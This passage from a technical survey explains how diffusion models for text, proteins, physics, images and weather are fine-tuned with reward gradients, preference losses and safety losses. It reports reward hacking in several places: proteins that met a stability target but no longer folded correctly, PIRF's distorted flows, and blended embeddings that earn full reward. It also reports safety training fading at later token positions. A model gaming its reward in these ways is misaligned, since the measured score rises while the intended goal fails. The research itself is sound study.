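The most common kind of text diffusion model hides tokens instead of adding random numbers. Generation starts with a response made entirely of blanks. In each pass, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for each blank. The sampler then fills a few blanks, usually those with the most confident predictions, and leaves the rest for later passes.

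The noise level t is now the probability of hiding each token during training. If y is the original text and y_t the version with blanks, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[ (1/t)·Σ log p_θ(y_i | y_t, c) ]

where the sum covers only the blanks. Suppose t = 0.5 and the training program turns "the cat sat down" into "the ___ sat ___". If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "down" 0.25, the loss is 2 × (0.69 + 1.39), or about 4.2.

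A second kind works much more like an image generator. It represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers, and learns to remove Gaussian noise added to the embeddings. They stay continuous until the last step of the rollout, which turns them into tokens. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) bases its experiments on ELF, a 2026 model of this kind.

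In both kinds, choosing a token blocks the reward gradient, because a small change to the weights usually leaves the chosen tokens the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, as it is for the hard object count.

### Blending words to recover a gradient

One way around the problem is to give the reward model a blend of possible words. Suppose the sentence is "The soup is ___" and the candidates are "cold", "warm" and "hot". For simplicity, let each word's embedding e be a single number, with −1 for "cold", 0 for "warm" and 1 for "hot". If the reward is R(e) = 1 − e², "warm" gets a reward of 1 and the other two words get 0.

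With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average embedding is −0.3. The reward at that point is 0.91, although the average reward for the real words is only 0.3. The slope at −0.3 is positive, so following the gradient shifts probability towards words with larger embeddings. The table shows the gradient for each word's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability.

| Word | Probability | Reward | Exact gradient | Blended words | Straight-through, if "cold" is drawn |
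|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.70 |
| warm | 0.3 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| hot | 0.2 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The exact gradient raises only the probability of "warm", while the blended version raises that of "hot" most. If "cold" and "hot" each ended up with a probability of 0.5, their average embedding would equal that of "warm", so the blend would earn the full reward even though every actual sentence would be wrong. The mid-grey pixel in the first section is an example of the same problem.

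The straight-through estimator, in the last column, draws a real word and scores that instead. The input to the reward model is

e_soft + stop-gradient(e_hard − e_soft)

where e_soft is the average embedding and e_hard is that of the drawn word. The two e_soft terms cancel in the forward pass, so the reward model reads a real word. The backward pass treats the input as the blend, which does have a gradient. In this example, drawing "warm" gives no gradient at all, and the average over all three possible draws equals the blended gradient. The scores are now accurate, but the direction is no better.

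### DRAKES: DNA and proteins

Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, used blending to backpropagate rewards through the sampler of a masked diffusion model. Their method, DRAKES, uses the Gumbel-softmax trick. Adding Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest result is equivalent to sampling a token according to those probabilities. DRAKES replaces the pick with a softmax, which gives every token a share. If the noisy values for three tokens are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 45%, 37% and 18%. A temperature of 0.1 gives 88%, 12% and almost nothing, which is closer to picking a single token but makes the gradient less stable.

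DRAKES adds a KL penalty, so its ideal solution is the reward-tilted distribution. In practice, DRAKES backpropagated through only part of the rollout, as in DRaFT-K. It was tested on DNA sequences that switch on genes in a type of liver cell, and on proteins that should be stable and fold into a requested shape.

| Measure | Before training | DRAKES | DRAKES without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
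| DNA: predicted activity | 0.17 | 5.61 | 6.44 |
| DNA: passed a separate activity check | 1.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Protein: predicted to be stable | 36.6% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Protein: predicted to fold correctly | 90.9% | 91.8% | 34.1% |
| Protein: both | 34.4% | 78.6% | 34.1% |

Without the penalty, every protein met the stability target but two-thirds no longer folded into the right shape, a clear case of reward hacking. With the penalty, DRAKES did better on proteins than the best sampling-time method, which reached 63.6%. On the separate DNA check, it barely beat a model trained on sequences labelled with their measured activity (92.5% against 92.1%).

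These results show that gradients can usefully pass through a discrete sampler, but the main comparisons include no policy-gradient method, so they don't show that gradients work better than scores alone. DNA has only four letters and proteins are built from 20 amino acids, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more. All the measurements come from predictive models, not laboratory tests.

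### Entropy-aware guidance for language

Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, bring reward gradients to diffusion language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their reward model is itself a language model, trained to score real text, so its scores become unreliable when a blended embedding is far from any real word. Their method, EntRGi, decides separately for each blank how much to blend:

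input = (1 − w)·e_soft + w·e_hard, with w = H/log K

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and K is the vocabulary size. The gradient again flows only through e_soft. In the soup example, w is 0.94, so the input is almost entirely the drawn word. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, w would be 0.36 and the blend would make up most of the input. That would do little harm, because a blend that is 90% one word is close to a real word.

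EntRGi steers generation without changing the model's weights. In each pass, it takes a few gradient steps on the logits of the blanks before filling some of them. Tejaswi and colleagues generated four guided answers per prompt and compared the best one with the best of four unguided answers. On three sets of prompts, EntRGi raised the reward from 2.99 to 3.91, from 1.65 to 2.44, and from 5.11 to 5.70. Scores from a separate judge model improved much less, by 0.02 to 0.10 on scores of about 4, and fell sharply with more than four gradient steps per pass.

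The team also used EntRGi's guided answers for training, in a method called Reward Guided Reinforcement Learning (RGRL) that makes the model more likely to produce them. The reward gradient therefore influences which answers the model learns from, but does not directly update the weights.

After the same number of training steps, RGRL's reward was up to 0.90 higher than that of diffu-GRPO, a common policy-gradient method for these models. The paper describes this as a 70% improvement, but the percentage depends on the reward scale's zero point. Computing the reward gradient also takes time, and RGRL was faster in wall-clock time in only one of four settings. The same reward model guided the answers and measured progress, so these results give little information about whether people would prefer RGRL's answers.

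### A critic for unfinished embeddings

Continuous models such as ELF avoid most of the problem because they pick tokens only at the last step. That step still blocks the gradient, and so does a reward computed by a program that checks answers. Han, Hu and Liu get around both obstacles with a critic, a second network that predicts from unfinished embeddings whether the checker will accept the finished answer. Like the network in LaSRO, the critic is a learned, differentiable substitute for the reward, but it takes intermediate states as input.

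Their method, CFRL, alternates between two kinds of update:

1. To train the generator, run it without gradients to a step in the middle of the rollout. Make one more denoising call with gradients switched on, and adjust the weights so that the critic predicts a higher chance of success.
2. To train the critic, generate complete answers, check them with the program and fit the critic's predictions to the verdicts.

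If V is the predicted chance of success, the gradient through the one denoising call is

(η·∂V/∂z + ∂V/∂x̂_0)·∂x̂_0/∂θ

Here z is the next noisy state, x̂_0 is the model's clean estimate, and η is how much that estimate contributes to z. The second term is there because ELF also feeds its clean estimate into the next denoising call. In practice CFRL maximises log(V/(1 − V)), the log-odds form described earlier. Maximising V itself lowered the best accuracy on one task by 4.0 points.

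The best version of the critic makes a prediction at every token position and combines these predictions, so each position gets its own signal. The table compares it with a critic that makes a single overall prediction and with CFRL's score-only version, which uses a policy gradient. All start from the same 105-million-parameter ELF model, which had already been trained on worked solutions.

| Accuracy (%) | Countdown | Sudoku | Knights and Knaves | Game24 |
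|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.8 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 44.0 |
| Scores only | 42.6 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 47.4 |
| Critic, one prediction | 47.4 | 64.1 | 76.5 | 51.2 |
| Critic, one per token | 49.7 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 58.2 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and Game24 is a version in which the target is always 24. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out which characters always lie. The critic outperforms scores alone by between 0.8 points on Sudoku and 10.8 on Game24. With a larger ELF model of 652 million parameters, the lead was 11.1 points on Countdown, 7.6 on Sudoku and 4.1 on Game24.

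Han and colleagues also tested the two gradients before any reinforcement learning. They split a set of Game24 rollouts in half, averaged the gradient over each half and checked whether the averages pointed the same way. The critic's gradients agreed from 256 rollouts onwards. The score-only gradients agreed no more than pure noise would, even with 2,048 rollouts. ELF adds random noise to every number in every embedding at almost every step, and estimating a policy gradient requires identifying which of those numbers affected the verdict.

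The critic is useful only if it is updated as the generator changes. Without further updates, Game24 accuracy first rose to 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic predicted almost certain success. The improvement also depended on the sampler. Training with the 64-step sampler raised Countdown accuracy with a 16-step sampler only from 23.8% to 24.3%. Further training on the model's own correct answers raised it to 45.6%.

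### Preference losses without a reward gradient

Preference losses avoid the need to differentiate through token choices because they work on stored text. Training hides some tokens of an existing answer and differentiates the probability the model assigns to the correct ones. The negative of the masked loss is a lower bound on the answer's log-likelihood. Substituting this bound for the log-likelihood adapts the DPO loss to masked text, much as Diffusion-DPO adapts it to images.

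*LLaDA2.0* uses this loss, with β = 0.1, in training two models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Each estimate of the bound comes from a single random choice of blanks. The preference pairs cover general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The larger model averaged 73.2 on a broad set of benchmarks, close to the 73.6 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an autoregressive model. A diffusion language model trained with such a loss can therefore be competitive, but the average reflects the whole training process, including the autoregressive model the developers started from.

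Pairs are expensive to collect, and much real feedback is just a thumbs up or down on one answer. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces ELBO-KTO, which can learn from such judgements. For each answer, let m = B_θ(y) − B_ref(y), the trained model's bound minus the reference model's, and let m̄ be the average of m over the training batch. The loss is

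λ·(1 − σ(β·s·(m − m̄)))

where s is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, and λ sets how much each kind counts. Training therefore raises good answers above the batch average and pushes bad ones below it. Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 1. If a good answer has m = 12 and a bad one has m = 4, the average is 8 and each loss is 0.40, down from 0.50 when the two were equal. The average enters as a constant.

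The method improved the answers of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a masked diffusion model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which preferred the trained model's answers in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, counting ties as half. A second OpenAI judge preferred them in 63.8% and 62.2%. None of these figures comes from human raters. Without the batch average, the win rates were 5 to 9 points lower. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, while the score on a common-sense reasoning test fell slightly.

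### Safety losses for every position

Safety training usually teaches a language model to start its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. In an autoregressive model, that refusal influences everything that follows. A diffusion language model can fill later positions first, so training it only to start with a refusal leaves the rest of the answer less protected.

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how long the effects of existing safety training last as a model writes a harmful answer. They compared the predictions of two safety-trained versions of LLaDA with those of the original model at each step. The predictions differed strongly at the first few steps, but the difference soon faded, whether the models filled in the text from left to right, in random order or in order of certainty.

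A2D changes the target of the ordinary masked loss. It masks random tokens in a harmful answer and trains the model to predict an end-of-text token at every masked position. For safe answers, the targets are the original tokens. Because the masks can be anywhere and their number varies, the model learns to stop at any position and at any stage of generation. The loss is differentiable and needs no reward model or new rollouts, only examples labelled as harmful or safe.

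The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across five safety tests, along with mathematics scores before and after A2D. VRPO is a preference loss that uses the likelihood bound described above.

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, VRPO | Harmful, A2D | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 21.6% | 6.8% | 41.4 | 40.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 48.6% | 9.1% | 46.9 | 44.8 |
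| Dream | 40.2% | 22.7% | 2.8% | 57.2 | 55.9 |

General knowledge and reasoning scores changed by less than one point, and coding scores stayed the same or improved by about three points. Jeung and colleagues also found no false refusals on a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Conventional refusal training did much worse, leaving LLaDA's harmful rate at 51.5% and lowering its mathematics score to 37.0.

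Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, focus on the middle of the answer instead. Their method, MOSA, searches the 20th to 60th tokens for the position where a stock refusal is most probable, and does the same for a harmful phrase. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities, with a KL penalty to limit other changes. This reward is a differentiable function of the model's own predictions and doesn't depend on a sampled answer, so the gradient can pass straight to the weights, even though Xie and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning.

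On two benchmarks, the original LLaDA gave harmful answers in 57% to 80% of cases, depending on the test and the judge. Applying the same training to the first tokens reduced this to between 22% and 36%, and MOSA reduced it to between 2% and 15%. Capability scores fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.3 in mathematics, from 66.4 to 65.9 in general knowledge and from 32.8 to 30.4 in coding.

Xie's team also found that LLaDA fills in its answers mostly from left to right, even though it could use any order. This freedom therefore only partly explains why later tokens need protection. Another reason is that the usual training rarely trains the model to return to a safe answer once it has started a harmful one.

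Yamabe and Sakuma (2026), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, train for that recovery directly by having the model safely finish partly filled answers that already contain words agreeing to a harmful request. They report that this makes harmful completions much less likely, with minimal effect on ordinary tasks.

### Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning

Reward gradients have not yet given language models a general advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. CFRL provides the best evidence in their favour, but it clearly outperforms only a policy gradient on the same continuous model, where policy gradients work badly. Han's team also trained GPT-2, an autoregressive model about the size of the smaller ELF, on the same tasks, and it learned from reward scores without using their gradients.

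| Accuracy (%) | ELF before | ELF with critic | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 42.8 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 60.9 |
| Sudoku | 64.0 | 68.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Knights and Knaves | 68.2 | 77.5 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| Game24 | 44.0 | 58.2 | 28.0 | 46.7 |

GPT-2 and ELF each finished ahead on two tasks. On Countdown and Game24, where GPT-2 had some early successes and room to improve, its scores-only training gained more than CFRL did. ELF's large lead on Sudoku existed before reinforcement learning, so the reward gradient can't explain it. A policy gradient is also easier to apply to GPT-2, because each answer involves one choice per token instead of random noise in thousands of numbers.

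The choice of starting model also matters. For Knights and Knaves, Han's team deliberately began with a half-trained ELF model. Four more passes through the worked solutions, without reinforcement learning, would have raised its accuracy to 99.7%, compared with the 77.5% that CFRL reached. Game24 is a fairer test of what the critic adds, because further training on worked solutions made the starting model there worse.

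Each of the four tasks has a program that can check answers exactly. Han's team has not tried CFRL on open-ended writing, where a learned reward model would have to replace the program. The critic would then be imitating a model that itself makes mistakes.

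## Should the criterion enter pre-training or come afterwards?

Nearly every method described so far starts from a finished model. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge et al., 2025) argues that this order is wasteful. Pre-training teaches the model to imitate images from the web whether or not users would like them. The next stage discards the weaker images, and reward training then narrows the outputs further. Including the criterion from the start could guide the model while it learns and allow the weaker images to stay in the training set.

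The objections to including the criterion in pre-training are mostly practical. Pre-training is the most expensive stage, and a developer who changes the criterion may have to repeat it. Early in training, the model's outputs are also close to noise, and a scorer built for finished images can't score them meaningfully.

### A physical law as a loss term

Physical laws are natural candidates for early training because they don't change. Engineers train diffusion models on simulated fluid flows or structures that obey a known equation, but the models' outputs often obey it only roughly. The residual R(x) measures how far an output x is from satisfying the equation and is zero when x satisfies it exactly.

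Bastek, Sun and Kochmann (2024), in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models*, add the squared residual to the denoising loss:

λ_t·‖x̂_0 − x_0‖² + w_t·‖R(x̂_0)‖²

Here x_0 is a training example, x̂_0 is the one-step clean estimate, and λ_t and w_t are weights that depend on the noise level. The gradient of the residual passes through a single network call, and training needs no rollouts.

The main test was Darcy flow, the slow movement of a fluid through a porous material. The model generates maps of the material's permeability and the fluid's pressure on a 64 × 64 grid. After training on 10,000 simulated examples, its residual was about 100 times smaller than that of an ordinary diffusion model. Training took 23% longer, and sampling took the same time. The gain was smaller for load-bearing structures, where a variant of the method cut the residual by 33% under familiar conditions and by 35%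 under unfamiliar ones.

### Why an average can break the law

The clean estimate is an average over possible outputs, and it may not satisfy a law even when every one of those outputs does. Suppose the law is x² = 1, so that R(x) = x² − 1. The toy pixel from the first section satisfies it, since black is −1 and white is +1. At pure noise the two are equally likely, so the estimate is 0, which violates the law. The table follows the earlier rollout.

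| Noise level t | One-step clean estimate | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These predictions are all correct, yet the loss penalises them. If the network predicts a at pure noise, its average denoising error is 1 + a². With a weight of η on the residual, the total is

1 + a² + η·(a² − 1)²

For η up to 0.5, the best prediction is still 0. For η = 2 it is either +0.87 or −0.87, so the network does best by predicting a colour before it has any information. If it predicts white for every noise draw, the sampler starts with a bias towards white.

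This problem doesn't arise with linear laws, because an average of solutions is also a solution. Darcy flow isn't linear in the permeability and pressure maps together, since its equation multiplies the permeability by the pressure gradient.

Bastek and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency and give the residual less weight at noisy states. They also tried replacing the estimate with a two-step rollout. This interfered less with the denoising loss, but training took 69% longer than usual and the residual on Darcy flow was higher than with the simple estimate. *Physics vs Distributions* (2025) likewise evaluates the residual on a more accurate prediction of the final sample.

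*Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* (Bien, Darouich and colleagues, 2026) points out another difficulty besides averaging, which is that an error of a given size may barely violate the equation near one solution and violate it badly near another. The model can then lower its loss by drifting towards solutions where errors are penalized less. It may even settle on solutions that never occur in the data, because an equation determines which outputs are possible but not how common they are.

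In the paper's experiments, the loss worked well on Darcy flow, where it reduced the average residual from 6.0 to 0.28 without moving the outputs away from the data. It failed on Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that develops steep fronts. Small weights on the loss reduced the residual from 0.25 to 0.11, but the distance between generated and real data rose from 0.12 to 0.57. Larger weights produced weak, smooth flows that satisfied the equation almost perfectly but looked little like the data. In a chemistry task, the share of valid molecular structures fell from 57% to 36%.

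Their remedy weights the prediction error by the residual's sensitivity at the real example:

‖J_R(x_0)·(x̂_0 − x_0)‖² / (‖J_R(x_0)‖² + γ)

J_R is the Jacobian of the residual, and γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model can no longer lower the loss by moving to a solution where the same error gives a smaller residual. In the x² = 1 example, the Jacobian has the same size at both real samples, so the new term is a multiple of the denoising error and the best prediction at pure noise stays at 0. With this loss, 60% of the molecular structures were valid. On Burgers' equation, the outputs moved closer to the data, but the residual fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

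### Teaching the law afterwards

*PIRF* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) fine-tunes a trained model using the negative squared residual as the reward. It scores the final output and backpropagates through the last one or two sampling steps, as in DRaFT. It updates only the network's high-resolution layers, because a physical equation mostly relates neighbouring points. The table compares average squared residuals for samples generated in 80 steps.

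| Equation | Training data | Ordinary model | Physics-informed loss | PIRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy | 16.44 | 18.34 | 14.23 | 1.29 |
| Burgers | 0.011 | 0.201 | 0.167 | 0.002 |
| Helmholtz | 1.10 | 2.88 | 1.33 | 0.17 |
| Poisson | 1.20 | 4.84 | 2.87 | 0.19 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 14.00 | 206.16 | 135.20 | 19.28 |

The method that adds the criterion after pre-training did better on every equation, but its own developers ran the comparison. When training from scratch with the physics-informed loss failed to converge, they started from the ordinary model instead, so some of the results labelled "early" also come from adding the criterion after pre-training.

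In the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the physics-informed loss reduced the Darcy residual by only 22%, against about a hundredfold in the original paper by Bastek and colleagues. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Bastek and colleagues computed the residual with the same numerical scheme that had produced their training examples, so the examples had a residual of almost zero. The training data in the comparison have a residual of 16.44, and the denoising term pulls the model back towards those data.

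PIRF's residuals are mostly lower than those of the simulations it learned from. This could mean that its outputs follow the physics more closely or that the model exploits the residual formula. Without its safeguards, PIRF hacked the reward, producing unnatural empty regions and distorted flows. The plausibility and variety of its outputs were checked only by eye.

### Scores as an input

For human preferences, Dufour's team found a way to train on good and bad images alike. Seven scorers first rate 16 million captioned images on qualities such as beauty and match to the caption. The program sorts each scorer's ratings into bins with equal numbers of images and gives the bin numbers s to the network as an extra input:

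‖v_θ(x_t, t, c, s) − (ε − x_0)‖²

This is the ordinary flow-matching loss with one more input. To get a good image, the user requests the top bin for every scorer.

MIRO trains the network to learn what images with given scores look like, so a request for top scores produces images like the best-rated training images. The loss treats high-scoring and low-scoring images alike, so training doesn't maximise a reward. In the earlier example, paintings of dogs scored 0.91 and photographs 0.90, so a model that maximised the reward drew only paintings. If both kinds fall in the top bin and 30% of the dogs there are photographs, an ideal MIRO model asked for top scores draws photographs 30% of the time. The scorers can be black boxes, since training never uses their gradients.

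In practice, guidance brings back some of the pressure of a reward. The sampler uses

v(s_high) + ω·(v(s_high) − v(s_low))

which exaggerates the difference between a request for top scores and one for bottom scores. Suppose one noisy state is four times as likely to lead to a top-scoring image as to a bottom-scoring one, and another only twice as likely. With ω = 5, guidance favours the first by an extra factor of about 2⁵, or 32. The models did best at strengths of about 5 to 7, and much stronger guidance oversaturated the images.

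The next table shows results for a model with 360 million parameters after 500,000 training steps in total.

| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without scores | 52 | 0.52 | 5.18 |
| Scores as inputs throughout | 57 | 1.06 | 6.28 |
| Scores as inputs for the last 50,000 steps | 56 | 0.88 | 6.22 |

MIRO matched the ordinary model's final aesthetic score in 19 times fewer steps and its final ImageReward score in 3.3 times fewer. These figures overstate how much faster it learns, because the ordinary model imitates the average training image while MIRO imitates the best. GenEval is a fairer measure because it was not one of the seven scorers used in MIRO's training.

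Detailed machine-written captions for half the training data raised MIRO's GenEval score to 68, compared with 57 for an ordinary model trained on the same captions. The much larger FLUX.1-dev scores 67 and needs about 370 times as much computation per image, though MIRO's small images, 256 pixels across, probably account for part of that difference. In *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), a model trained on a much smaller dataset also gained 5 points on GenEval from MIRO, and its ImageReward score rose from −0.12 to 0.29.

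The last row of the table is the most direct test of timing, because only the point at which the scores were introduced changed. Adding them only in the final tenth of training produced almost all of the aesthetic gain, four of the five GenEval points and two-thirds of the ImageReward gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on starting early.

### Adding a reward during distillation

The criterion can also enter during distillation, between pre-training and fine-tuning. Distillation trains a student model to reproduce in a few steps what a teacher produces in many. Backpropagation through so few steps takes less compute. The clean estimate is also better, because an ideal student jumps to one plausible output instead of the average. In the x² = 1 example, it would land near +1 or −1, where the residual is correct. *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained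 Generation* (2025) moves the physical law to this stage because of the averaging problem.

Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, first distil the teacher without a reward. They then generate an output with the student, add noise to it, denoise it in one step to get x̂_0, and adjust the weights to move x̂_0 in the direction

(m_ref − m_student) + λ·∇R(x̂_0)

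In this formula, R is a reward, not a residual. m_ref is the average clean output that a frozen reference model predicts after the program adds some noise back in, and m_student is the corresponding average for the student, which a helper network learns to predict. The first term keeps the student close to the reference, and the second follows the reward gradient.

The team applied this to GenCast, a weather model that needs 59 network calls for each 12-hour forecast. The reward was the negative of a standard forecasting error, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For two forecasts a and b and an observed value y, it is

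½·(|a − y| + |b − y|) − ½·|a − b|

If the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, the pair of forecasts 18 and 18 has an error of 2, while the pair 18 and 22 has an error of 0. The score therefore rewards a spread of forecasts that reflects real uncertainty.

| Eight-step student | Improvement in CRPS over teacher | Forecast measures on which it beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | −1.32% | 4.9% |
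| Tuned distillation | 0.82% | 75.0% |
| With reward, on stored data | 1.11% | 89.2% |
| With reward, on its own outputs | 1.51% | 93.0% |

The distilled weather model was 7.5 times faster than its teacher and slightly more accurate. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was both the training reward and the test metric. Training used only 12-hour forecasts, though, and the advantage grew in forecasts up to a week ahead. The reward phase also doubled the number of distillation steps, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

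Jacq and colleagues kept distillation and reward optimisation separate because, when the two are merged, the reward moves the student's outputs away from the teacher's training data and the teacher's corrections become unreliable. Other researchers combine them from the start. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights the early distillation by reward and maximises the reward directly only later.

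*Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a student image generator towards a reward-tilted version of its teacher. As with any reward-tilted target, this amounts to maximising the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which here is the distillation objective. The four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored 1.30 on ImageReward, which it had not trained on, while the teacher scored 1.08 with 100 network calls.

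The reward gradient contributed little to such gains. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a policy gradient for the first three steps raised PickScore from 22.51 to 23.45, and backpropagation through the last step raised it only to 23.57. However, black-box rewards remain awkward to use with few-step models. *Reinforcing Few-Step Diffusion Models via Shadow Posterior Matching* (2026) notes that methods such as DiffusionNFT and RAM assume an ordinary diffusion model.

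### Changing the criterion later

MIRO allows the balance between existing scorers to be changed without retraining. Requesting a lower aesthetic score raised GenEval from 68 to 75, while the aesthetic score fell from 6.28 to 5.24. Adding a criterion, however, requires scoring the whole dataset again and further training. The original scoring took 369 GPU-hours, compared with about three for a complete SERF run on a finished model. This extra work hardly matters if the criterion is a physical law, since nobody expects to revise it.

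The objection that scorers can't judge an untrained model's outputs applies to only some of the methods that use the criterion during pre-training. *GDMD* (2026) reports unreliable rewards early in distillation, when outputs are still noisy, and rewards would presumably be even less reliable for a network with random weights. MIRO avoids the problem because its scorers rate only the training images. A residual is well defined for any output, but the failed runs in the *PIRF* experiments suggest that its gradient can still destabilise training from scratch.

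For preferences, no one seems to have directly compared conditioning on scores from the start with pre-training the same model normally and then training it with a reward, at equal total compute. Dufour's team varied the timing but used its own method both times. For physical laws, Yuan and colleagues changed both the method and the timing.

Even less is known about which kind of change lasts longer. Later fine-tuning can bring back concepts that developers removed from a finished model. Using the criterion in pre-training may not make its effect more secure, because a MIRO model learns to produce low-scoring images as well as high-scoring ones, and anyone who controls its inputs can ask for the low-scoring ones. This control is convenient when the criterion measures taste, but it is a serious weakness if the criterion is a safety rule. Researchers would have to fine-tune an early-trained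 and a late-trained model on the same unrelated data and measure how well each still met the criterion to settle the question. No such experiment appears to have been published.
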